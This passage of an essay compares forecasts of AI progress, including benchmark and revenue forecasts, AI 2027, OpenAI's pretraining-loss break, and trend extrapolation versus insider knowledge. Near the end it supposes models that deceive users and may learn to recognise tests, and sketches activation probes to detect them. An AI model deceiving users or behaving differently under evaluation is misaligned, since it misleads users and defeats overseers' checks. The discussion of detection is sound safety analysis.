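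Yann LeCun, another pioneer, made the opposite kind of error. In an interview in January 2022 he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but he said this information "is just not present in any text," so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from reading. Within about a year, language models were answering the question correctly. LeCun may have been nearly right about the texts, since few people write down anything so obvious, but his conclusion didn't follow, because a model can apparently work out an unstated fact from many indirect descriptions. One example does not refute his broader view that text alone gives a poor grasp of the physical world.

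The psychologist Gary Marcus tested language models on similar questions about everyday life. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reported that GPT-3, given a story about someone who drank cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it, wrote that the person died. They argued that such models learn how words go together, not how the world works, and that more data would not make them trustworthy. Later models handled the juice example correctly. In March 2022 Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, less than four months before the record on MATH rose from 7 to 50 per cent. His complaint that language models state falsehoods with confidence has held up better. Like many such critics, he seldom gave dates or probabilities, so it is hard to score him fairly.

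### Trends, mechanisms and mixtures

Here are the main forecasts with the methods behind them:

| Made | Forecast | Method | Predicted | Happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Researchers: milestones reached by early 2023 | Judgment | About 9 of 32 | 10 | Very small |
| 2016 | Brundage: median Atari score at year's end | Trend | 190–250% | About that range | Very small |
| 2016 | Hinton: AI better than radiologists | Mechanism | 5 years, perhaps 10 | Record training places in 2025 | Too fast |
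| 2020 | Cotra: yearly growth in effective computation | Mixture | 3.6 times | 10.7 times | Too slow |
| 2021 | Hypermind: MATH, June 2022 | Mixture | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| 2021 | Kokotajlo: AI up to 2026 | Mixture, mostly mechanism | Chatbots, then reasoning, then agents | The same order | Small for AI, too fast for its effects on politics |
| 2021–22 | Christiano and Yudkowsky: olympiad gold by 2025 | Judgment | 8% and at least 16% | Gold in 2025 | Too slow |
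| 2022 | LeCun: the object on the table | Mechanism | Never, from text | About a year | Too slow |
| 2022 | Steinhardt: MATH, June 2023 | Mixture | Slightly over 69.6% | 69.6% | Very small |

Arguments from mechanism produced both the best long-range forecast in the table and the two worst. The only forecast based purely on a trend succeeded, but it covered less than a year and used a series that Brundage had chosen himself. These cases are too few to show which method is better. Forecasters also chose their own methods, and people tend to argue from mechanism on questions that have no series to extrapolate, which are usually harder.

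These forecasts are also a biased sample. People still quote Hinton and LeCun because they were so confident and so wrong, and they read Kokotajlo's essay because it came true. Hardly anyone remembers the equally confident arguments of 2016 or 2021 that turned out half right. The errors are correlated too. The misses on MATH, MMLU and the olympiad have much the same cause, which is that language models learned to reason sooner than people expected, so they count as little more than one surprise.

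The cases are more informative about how each method fails. Extrapolating trends failed when the forecaster picked an unrepresentative series, as Cotra did, or when the series was flat until it suddenly jumped, as with MATH. Mechanistic arguments did worst when forecasters used them to conclude that something was impossible, or to predict the future of a profession directly from what a program can do. Kokotajlo and Steinhardt did better by using their knowledge to work out which improvements developers would probably make next.

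## How have forecasts made since 2023 fared?

People who forecast AI after 2023 had longer data series than earlier forecasters and knew how badly some of those forecasters had underestimated language models. Some of their forecasts for 2025 were too high and others too low, but most of their forecasts for 2026 were again too low.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest's survey asked what the best scores on five benchmarks would be a year later. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

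| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research (1 = expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

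The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact. Soon after the survey opened, however, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record score from 2 to 24 per cent, so people who answered later had to predict a much smaller rise.

The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. A few dozen respondents had explained their answers, and Epoch AI suggests two main reasons for the error. Some respondents argued only that the test was hard, without extrapolating from existing scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because evidence that a model was good at cyberattacks would attract scrutiny. This second argument, which resembles Cotra's reason in 2020 for expecting slower progress in algorithms, was plausible but made the forecast worse.

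Forecasters predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved. Some argued that scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb, and others that companies were training their models to do well on this test. Epoch AI thought both arguments were sound but could not fully explain why the record stopped at 81 per cent.

The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. That doesn't explain the whole miss, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most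 important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. It raised three ratings, and the median forecasts for those increases had been 60, 65 and 30 per cent. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50 per cent each time, but three questions are too few to show much. The 30 per cent forecast was for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, where many respondents doubted that models could give much help to people without expertise.

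Cotra came third in the survey. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she had forecast at $17 billion.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then speeds up dramatically. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. They measured actual progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so at 50 per cent, six months of predicted progress takes a year. They put the overall pace at about 65 per cent, and raised this to about 75 per cent after a preliminary analysis of data up to July 2026.

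The pace differed greatly between predictions. In the scenario, the record on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the actual record reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by type before averaging, but the plain average of the individual predictions was already 75 per cent in February, and the median was 84.

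They also found that METR's time horizon, measured at 80 per cent success, had grown almost exactly as fast as a typical run of their forecasting model implied. But the graph they had published in 2025 contained an error and showed much faster growth. The actual pace was only 66 per cent of the pace shown in that graph.

### Forecasts for 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a panel called LEAP, which collected forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored some of these forecasts along with his own:

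| Measure | Most forecasters | Todd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Lower than Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | Lower than Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | – | 5.7% |

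Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Experts also did better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

Revenue forecasts were again too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high.

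The worst forecasts were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had expected having new ideas to be much harder for AI than answering hard questions with known answers, like those in FrontierMath.

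Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. At the start of 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also treated equal rises in percentage points as equal progress, although a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark is about as big a step as one from 10 to 20.

The second mistake can matter a lot. Suppose that at the end of 2025 a forecaster knew that the record on FrontierMath had risen from 2 to 40.7 per cent in a year. Adding points at the same rate gives about 70 per cent by September 2026. The S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, on which the odds of a correct answer grow by a constant factor each year, gives 91 per cent, close to the actual 94. But if the forecaster had replaced the initial 2 per cent with the 24 per cent that OpenAI announced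 for o3 in the same month, the same curve would have given only 55 per cent.

### Extending the time horizon and Epoch's index

Extrapolations of METR's time horizon were mostly too low. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2.3 hours in August 2025. By the following February, a doubling every seven months would have raised this to about 4 hours, and a doubling every four months to about 6.5. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, with an uncertainty range that included the 6.5-hour forecast but not the 4-hour one.

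In 2025 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted that the horizon would double about every 170 days for the next two years, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts. Extrapolating from GPT-5's horizon at that rate gives just under 5 hours for February 2026, which is also too low. Early in 2026, when the longest horizon METR had reported was just under 5 hours, Cotra predicted that the longest reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. By February METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already half that, and Cotra wrote that she had underestimated AI again.

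Cotra's forecast for Epoch's index has been much more accurate. The record was 154 points and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she predicted 169 for the end of 2026. At that rate, the record would have reached about 167 by mid-September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166. At the rate from before the 2024 speed-up, about 8 points a year, it would have reached only 161. Simple extrapolation therefore worked well, provided the forecaster used only the recent part of the series.

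### Predictions with a deadline

Other forecasters predict particular events instead of scores. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. A slightly smaller share of the 30 predictions from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions came true, with 12 true, 9 partly true and 9 failed.

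These figures are hard to compare with other records. The predictions have no probabilities, the people who make them also grade them, and most concern events that are unlikely in any one year. A forecaster who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen might get more right. The pattern of errors is more useful. In an analysis of the editions up to 2024, which gave half marks for partial hits, predictions about products and company behaviour scored 75 per cent, while those about investment and geopolitics scored 38 per cent. Many of the wrong predictions had the direction right but expected the change too soon. For example, one prediction in 2023 was that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but it took longer.

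*2025 in AI predictions* seems at first to contradict Todd. Of 12 predictions about 2025 that it graded, nine overestimated AI. Elon Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, which the collection marks false in the relevant sense. The only fully correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, who said that no single system would manage more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of the year.

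The two records differ partly because they cover different people. Todd looked mainly at panels whose members all answered the same questions, whereas the collection contains statements that someone found notable, and people who expect little to happen seldom make notable predictions about the next year. Deadlines also contribute to the difference. One forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. He was wrong by about nine months, while the median researcher in the 2024 survey was wrong by nearly three decades.

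### The acceleration in pretraining loss

The biggest break from a trend in 2026 came in a data series that no one outside OpenAI had seen before. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 models that the company had trained since GPT-3.5. The losses measure how well each model predicted unseen code from OpenAI after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

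Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for the evaluator METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2 per cent a year before that date and 17 per cent a year after it.

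Extending the old line from February to November would have given a predicted fall of about 0.017, whereas the new rate gives 0.117. A standard scaling law would also have failed, because it implies that progress slows unless growth in computing power keeps accelerating. For example, if the part of the loss above the floor starts at 1 and shrinks by 19 per cent each year, it falls by 0.19 in the first year, 0.15 in the second and 0.12 in the third.

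The factor of seven is uncertain. Cotra and Denain chose the date of the break to fit the data, and only a few models came after it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the set of test code is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the figures don't correct for this, they could understate the earlier progress and exaggerate the contrast, but a change made in 2024 could not by itself cause a break in 2026.

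The break in loss did not produce a similar break in measured abilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A forecaster who had followed only OpenAI's loss would have missed most of the progress of 2024 and 2025 and been surprised in 2026, when Epoch's index stayed on its trend line.

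In a note reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that the difference may arise because models vary in how well they use a long output. A model that predicts single tokens much better than its predecessors may gain less than they did from writing out its reasoning, so its test scores would rise less than expected from its loss. METR says the note was checked less thoroughly than its usual research.

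### Who saw it coming?

Nobody outside OpenAI could have extrapolated its losses, because it kept them private until 22 November. Todd had nevertheless predicted in March 2025 that four sources of progress, including pretraining and reinforcement learning, would all continue to work through 2028. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's figures as support for the same view of pretraining. However, Todd did not predict that improvement would speed up.

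Public knowledge about OpenAI might have allowed a better forecast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on METR's analysis, points out that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the jump may include gains from earlier research that had not yet reached a finished model. Suppose research makes it possible to cut the loss by 0.06 a year, but for two years finished models improve by only 0.02 a year. If the company adds the unused 0.08 to the third year's 0.06, the loss falls by 0.14 that year, seven times the earlier rate, even though research has not sped up.

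This is the kind of specific fact about a case that could justify departing from a trend. However, gw made the argument after seeing the data. To predict this beforehand, a forecaster would have had to know that OpenAI would solve its problems, and roughly when. If the explanation is right, the fall in loss should slow in 2027, once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in pretraining as early as that year.

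*AI 2027* predicted that AI progress would accelerate because AI would speed up AI research. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that this was happening more slowly than in the scenario. By November Mowshowitz put it several months ahead of the scenario, because METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before October 2025 and attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause.

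The claim implies a very large effect on researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Computing power is growing no faster than before, so doubling overall progress would require software discoveries to come perhaps two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits, though people are often poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

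In a late-2026 entry on METR's findings in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and a less dramatic explanation may be that Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. If so, *AI 2027* was right about the acceleration but not yet about its cause.

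Many specialists were surprised. Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could speed up its own development, wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and improving faster (Davidson 2026, in *Updates from METR report*). Cotra thinks METR's findings point to much earlier dates for powerful AI than most researchers outside AI companies had projected.

Even people who have seen a company's internal evidence can be unsure what it means. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it.

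### Trends, insiders and mixtures

The most accurate forecast of broad progress over about a year extended the recent trend in Epoch's index. Todd and many of the panellists did worse partly because they expected a return to slower growth. But this is one success on one series, and nobody had said in advance that Epoch's index would be the fair test. Most extrapolations underestimated the growth of both the time horizon and revenue.

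Insiders had information that nobody else could use, such as OpenAI's losses, and their general expectation of rapid progress was right. They were less reliable about dates, which were sometimes too early and sometimes too late. For example, in 2025 OpenAI said it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but in September 2026 it published its own system's solution to the Millennium Prize problem.

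*AI 2027*, which combined trends with reasoning about mechanisms, predicted faster progress than occurred, but its error was smaller than most panels'. Progress has run at 75 per cent of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. It also described events that no index could predict, such as the spread of coding agents. This makes it the best of the detailed forecasts, although the index trend gave a better estimate of the overall rate.

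Optimism may account for some of this success. Suppose eight of ten predicted breakthroughs happen. An optimist who gives all ten an 80 per cent chance gets a Brier score of 0.16. A more discerning forecaster, who gives 50 per cent to the eight that happen and 10 per cent to the two that don't, gets a worse score of 0.20, even though only this forecaster distinguished between the two groups. If progress had been slower and only four of those eight had happened, the discerning forecaster would still have scored 0.20, but the optimist would have scored 0.40.

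Skill can be separated from optimism by looking for forecasters who were right about what would be slow as well as what would be fast. Todd passes part of this test, since he correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, though many others expected the same. The AI Digest's survey is another check, because the 2025 results fell on both sides of its forecasts. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the rest, but they were no more accurate.

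## Should detailed knowledge of AI systems count for less than a trend model?

One of the best forecasts for 2026 came from simply extending the recent trend in Epoch's index, which takes no knowledge of how AI works. Someone who had read Meehl might have expected this, by the following argument:

1. Experts who know a case in detail rarely predict better than a simple rule.
2. Forecasting AI progress is like the tasks on which psychologists compared experts with rules.
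3. A trend model plays the part of the rule, and people who work on AI play the part of the experts.
4. Therefore, when these people disagree with a trend model, they should defer to it.

The economist Robin Hanson (2005) made an early version of this argument in a mailing list post, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. He quoted Tetlock and Mellers on two ways to forecast. Forecasters taking the inside view concentrate on the case at hand, while those taking the outside view ignore its details and rely on variables that have predicted similar cases well. Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of checking how long similar innovations took. Yudkowsky replied that no past event was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive. Hanson answered that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude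 outside view is usually a big improvement, and compared this with the success of simple linear models.

### How well do the premises hold?

The evidence that experts rarely beat rules is strong, but it mostly concerns how people combine facts. Meehl's experts often weighed the evidence badly or inconsistently, yet Dawes found that experts were good at choosing what to look for. An AI researcher's knowledge might therefore improve a forecast if the forecaster added it to a rule. For example, a forecaster could ask 20 researchers every year whether progress will speed up, and test whether adding their average answer to a trend model makes the model more accurate.

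A trend model is a more doubtful match for the actuarial rule. Tetlock and Mellers counted extrapolating trends as part of the inside view, presumably because a trend in a case's own history is a detail of that case. An outside view of AI would look at other technologies. So the studies that favour the outside view don't directly support trend models of AI, and trust in those models has to rest on their own short record.

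Kokotajlo complained about this confusion in 2021, in *Taboo "Outside View"*. The methods he had heard people call an outside view included counting similar past events, extrapolating trends, deferring to surveys, correcting for a suspected bias and doubting anything that sounds like science fiction. Cotra's biological anchors were on both this list and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of the people who used the term had a reference class in mind, and he thought the other methods benefited from the good reputation of reference classes.

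Some readers disagreed. One still found the terms useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments about mechanisms, without assuming that either kind is better. That use seems harmless. But Kokotajlo was right that Meehl's studies don't support a forecaster who lowers a probability because an outcome sounds strange. The rules in those studies were explicit, and researchers checked them against outcomes.

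### Hanson's growth modes

In 2008 Hanson proposed a reference class for a sudden acceleration caused by AI or some other technology, made up of the great accelerations of the past. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, lists the figures:

| Period | Began | What doubled | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | Brain size | 34 million years |
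| Human hunters | 2 million BC | Population | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 4700 BC | Economy | 860 years |
| Industry | About 1730 | Economy | 58 years at first, about 15 now |

If we use today's figure for industry, growth in each period was between 57 and 267 times faster than in the one before. Another change of this size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to somewhere between three weeks and three months. Hanson expected a doubling time of a week to a month, and thought the change might already be overdue.

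Hanson's series contains only three transitions, and the quantity that doubles changes along the way. In *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017), Stuart Armstrong suggests trusting an unexplained trend if there is plenty of data and a common cause is likely. He thinks Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, meets these conditions. He thinks Hanson's series does not, because it has so few points and each transition seems to have its own local causes. The trends in AI test scores fall somewhere in between. They rest on dozens of models over a few years, and growth in computing power is a plausible common cause.

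Yudkowsky complained that people choose the reference class that suits them, which he called "reference class tennis". One writer had grouped AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, and said those beliefs had never come true. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which suggest an enormous change. He accepted the outside view for tasks that people repeat under much the same conditions. For example, Japanese students in one experiment expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they usually had with similar work.

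Hanson replied that he had considered many other arguments about AI too. He thought the real issue was how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are, and that outside views tend to use familiar, measurable quantities and short chains of inference. This is a good reason to start from a trend, since long chains of inference lose certainty at every step. But it doesn't help choose between two reference classes whose figures are equally easy to measure.

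### When the causes of a trend change

Yudkowsky's other objection comes from economics. In the 1970s Robert Lucas explained why a known trade-off between inflation and unemployment had stopped holding. Economists had observed the trade-off while the Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. Once the Federal Reserve stopped trying, in order to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the trade-off shifted.

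In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky considers Moore's Law, which depends on how fast human engineers work. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months and computers take over the engineering. The first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9 and then 4.5, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. Yudkowsky does not believe the 36-month figure, but he thinks the calculation shows that progress would speed up.

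Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *The Weak Inside View* (2008), and a reader pointed out that engineers already used computers to design chips. Each generation of chips is also harder to design than the last, so more help from machines might only keep the pace steady. This serious objection also applies to AI research. A company whose AI triples its researchers' output will not speed up if the remaining problems are three times as hard.

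Yudkowsky also wrote in 2008 that he would not bet against someone who extended Moore's Law to 2015. He and Hanson therefore disagreed mainly about forecasts that extend past a change in what drives the trend. Yudkowsky admitted that his method yields only loose conclusions, such as that things should speed up, so it gives little help to a forecaster who needs a date.

Hanson's method gave dates, but they differed greatly. His growth modes implied that another transition, whether caused by AI or something else, would be well overdue within a century. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that the boom at the time looked like earlier ones. It no longer does, because it has produced systems that solved famous open problems in mathematics, which no earlier boom did. Hanson also appealed to inside knowledge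 when he said that researchers with long experience were the best source on how close AI was, but researchers' forecasts about mathematics were wrong by decades.

### Yudkowsky on biological anchors

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would match this by about 2010, and that AI as capable as people would arrive around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but AI as capable as people did not arrive around then.

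Yudkowsky says the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at that level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of only the first. Yudkowsky thinks that ignorance of either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast.

Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's 2020 report for similar reasons. According to Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, the report gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Yudkowsky expected it sooner. He was right that the forecast was fragile, because Cotra's error about algorithms was enough to make it wrong. But the method was better than he thought. Alexander describes a later version of the model that gave a date of 2043, or 2030 with the growth rates researchers have since measured.

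Yudkowsky also expected some new approach to make such calculations irrelevant, but Alexander finds that none has yet. He counts only two bends in the trends, one around 2010 in the size of training runs and one around 2024 in time horizons.

### Sceptics of extrapolation

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), Samuel Hammond blames "exponential blindness" for people's repeated underestimates of AI. His example is *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), in which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons. They estimated that growth stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025, although they said it was not clear that progress would level off. Hammond says new models from OpenAI and Anthropic effectively refuted the paper on the day it appeared.

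An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the turning point. If the turning point was GPT-5's horizon of 2.3 hours in August 2025, the curve could never rise above 4.6 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 the following February was 12 hours, and even the bottom of its range was 5.3. Hammond was right about the result. But the S-curve is just as mechanical as the exponential, and the researchers fitted it to the same measurements, so people told to defer to the trend would still have to choose which curve to use.

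Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that we can learn much about AI's effects from test scores. *Lab vs. Life* reports that they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they contrast their view with *AI 2027* in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products companies build with it, people's first use of those products, and the slower changes that adapt work to them. A language model is an invention and an AI code editor is a product, so testing the model does not show whether the editor is useful.

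They accept that scores will keep rising. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), a joint statement by the two camps, Kapoor and colleagues expect models to reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028. They also expect AI to keep failing at some routine tasks, and to remain unsuitable where errors are intolerable, until at least 2029. Scores on FrontierMath had already reached 94 per cent by September 2026, which fits the first forecast. The second can't be confirmed for another three years.

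Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is closer to Hanson's original outside view than extrapolating a benchmark is, because Narayanan and Kapoor rely on how earlier technologies spread. Radiologists' continued employment supports their argument, but AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most people forecast.

### How forecasting AI differs from Meehl's studies

AI progress has only one history, which weakens a trend model more than it weakens the forecasts of insiders, who may know why that history went as it did. Burgess could count what had happened to hundreds of men with similar scores, but nobody can count how often AI trends last. A crude substitute is to assume that we are at a random point in the trend's life. The chance that a trend which has lasted n years will last at least m more is then n/(n + m). Time horizons have grown exponentially for about seven years, so the chance of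 three more would be 70 per cent. The faster growth in Epoch's index is only about two years old, so its chance of lasting three more would be 40 per cent.

Without an agreed reference class, the claim that the outside view gives a single answer is hard to defend. Forecasts of economic growth show how much the choice of reference class matters. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another acceleration, given how much growth sped up over earlier history. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026) contrasts a reasonable inside view, that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less, with a model of world output since at least 10,000 BC. Here the inside view is the cautious one, although people often use "outside view" to mean caution.

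Insiders get little feedback on long-range forecasts, so their intuitions about the 2040s deserve little weight. But an engineer who predicts the loss of a training run learns the answer within weeks or months, and may do this dozens of times. Intuitions about the next training run could therefore meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthiness, even if intuitions about the next decade don't.

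AI companies decide how many chips to buy and which skills to train, whereas the psychologists who predicted students' grades did not decide what the students would learn. The companies' plans are therefore evidence about what will happen. Companies can also sustain a trend by aiming for it. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep up with Moore's Law, though he had no way to check. If AI companies do the same, progress may look smooth while spending rises steeply, and the trend could break when they can no longer afford it.

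Plans are less reliable about timing. In another experiment, people who described where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. AI company leaders were also too optimistic about dates in the forecasts that Todd scored. A forecaster can therefore use what insiders say about their next step but assume it will take longer than they expect.

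Insiders have the clearest advantage when results are unpublished. OpenAI's staff knew about the sudden improvement in its pretraining losses months before outsiders did. Outsiders also see only what a company chooses to release. Suppose half of a company's results beat the public trend, and it publishes 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the others. Then 80 per cent of the published results will beat the trend. If the company withholds a result, there is only a 20 per cent chance that it beat the trend.

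Incentives are a reason to discount what insiders say in public. Companies raise money by promising rapid progress, and Hanson suspected that people also like the inside view because it shows off their knowledge. But the bias is not always towards optimism. OpenAI's forecast of AI discoveries in 2026, for example, proved far too modest. A statistician can correct for an insider who is always too optimistic by the same amount, but it is much harder to correct for one who exaggerates when money is short and plays down a model's abilities when regulators are watching.

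Given these differences, the comparison with Meehl's experts is fairly good for insiders' intuitive long-range forecasts, but poor for forecasts of the next year or so, because insiders may have results that the trend model lacks.

### Knowledge of networks and knowledge of laboratories

"Insider" can mean someone who understands how a network computes or someone who knows what a laboratory will do next, and many people know much more about one than the other. An interpretability researcher, for example, might know which neurons a model uses for arithmetic but not how many chips the company has ordered.

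The finance manager's knowledge is probably more useful for forecasting the next model's scores. Researchers have not yet used interpretability to predict a larger model's abilities, whereas chip orders and the results of small trial runs bear directly on how good the model will be. Kokotajlo and Steinhardt also forecast well by working out what developers would do next, while LeCun went wrong by relying on a general view of what a network could learn from text.

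It therefore helps to ask insiders what they have seen that outsiders have not. An engineer's report that a new method worked in six trial runs of increasing size is evidence of this kind. If the engineer says instead that language models can't really reason, that is a theory, and outsiders can judge its track record for themselves.

### Which question the forecast has to answer

A trend suits questions about a series measured for years, such as when a model will reach a certain score. It doesn't help predict whether a particular model will deceive its users. Two models could both score 166 on Epoch's index even if only one misleads people when it fails at a task. Even a falling rate of deception in tests would be hard to extrapolate, because models might be getting better at recognising the tests.

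Detailed knowledge of the model is indispensable here, but a formula can use it in place of someone's overall impression. Suppose 10 per cent of similar models deceive users, and a probe of a model's activations flags 80 per cent of those that do and 5 per cent of those that don't. By Bayes' theorem, a flagged model has a 64 per cent chance of being deceptive, and an unflagged one has a 2 per cent chance. The probe relies on knowledge of the network's internals, but the calculation is as mechanical as Burgess's table. To find the probe's error rates, researchers would need many models that they knew to be honest or deceptive. They could train some for the purpose, though models that became deceptive by accident might look different inside.

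Questions about jobs or economic growth need different evidence. A forecaster can reasonably start from how quickly hospitals and firms adopted earlier technologies, then adjust for what is unusual about AI, such as how cheaply companies can copy it.

### What would count as a broken leg for an AI trend?

Here is how some possible reasons for departing from an AI trend compare on the four features that, for Meehl, made the broken leg a safe reason to override:

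| Fact | Objective? | Effect nearly certain? | Independent of other factors? | Free of doubtful theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished, unreleased model already beats the forecast | Yes | Yes, if the company publishes the score | Mostly | Yes |
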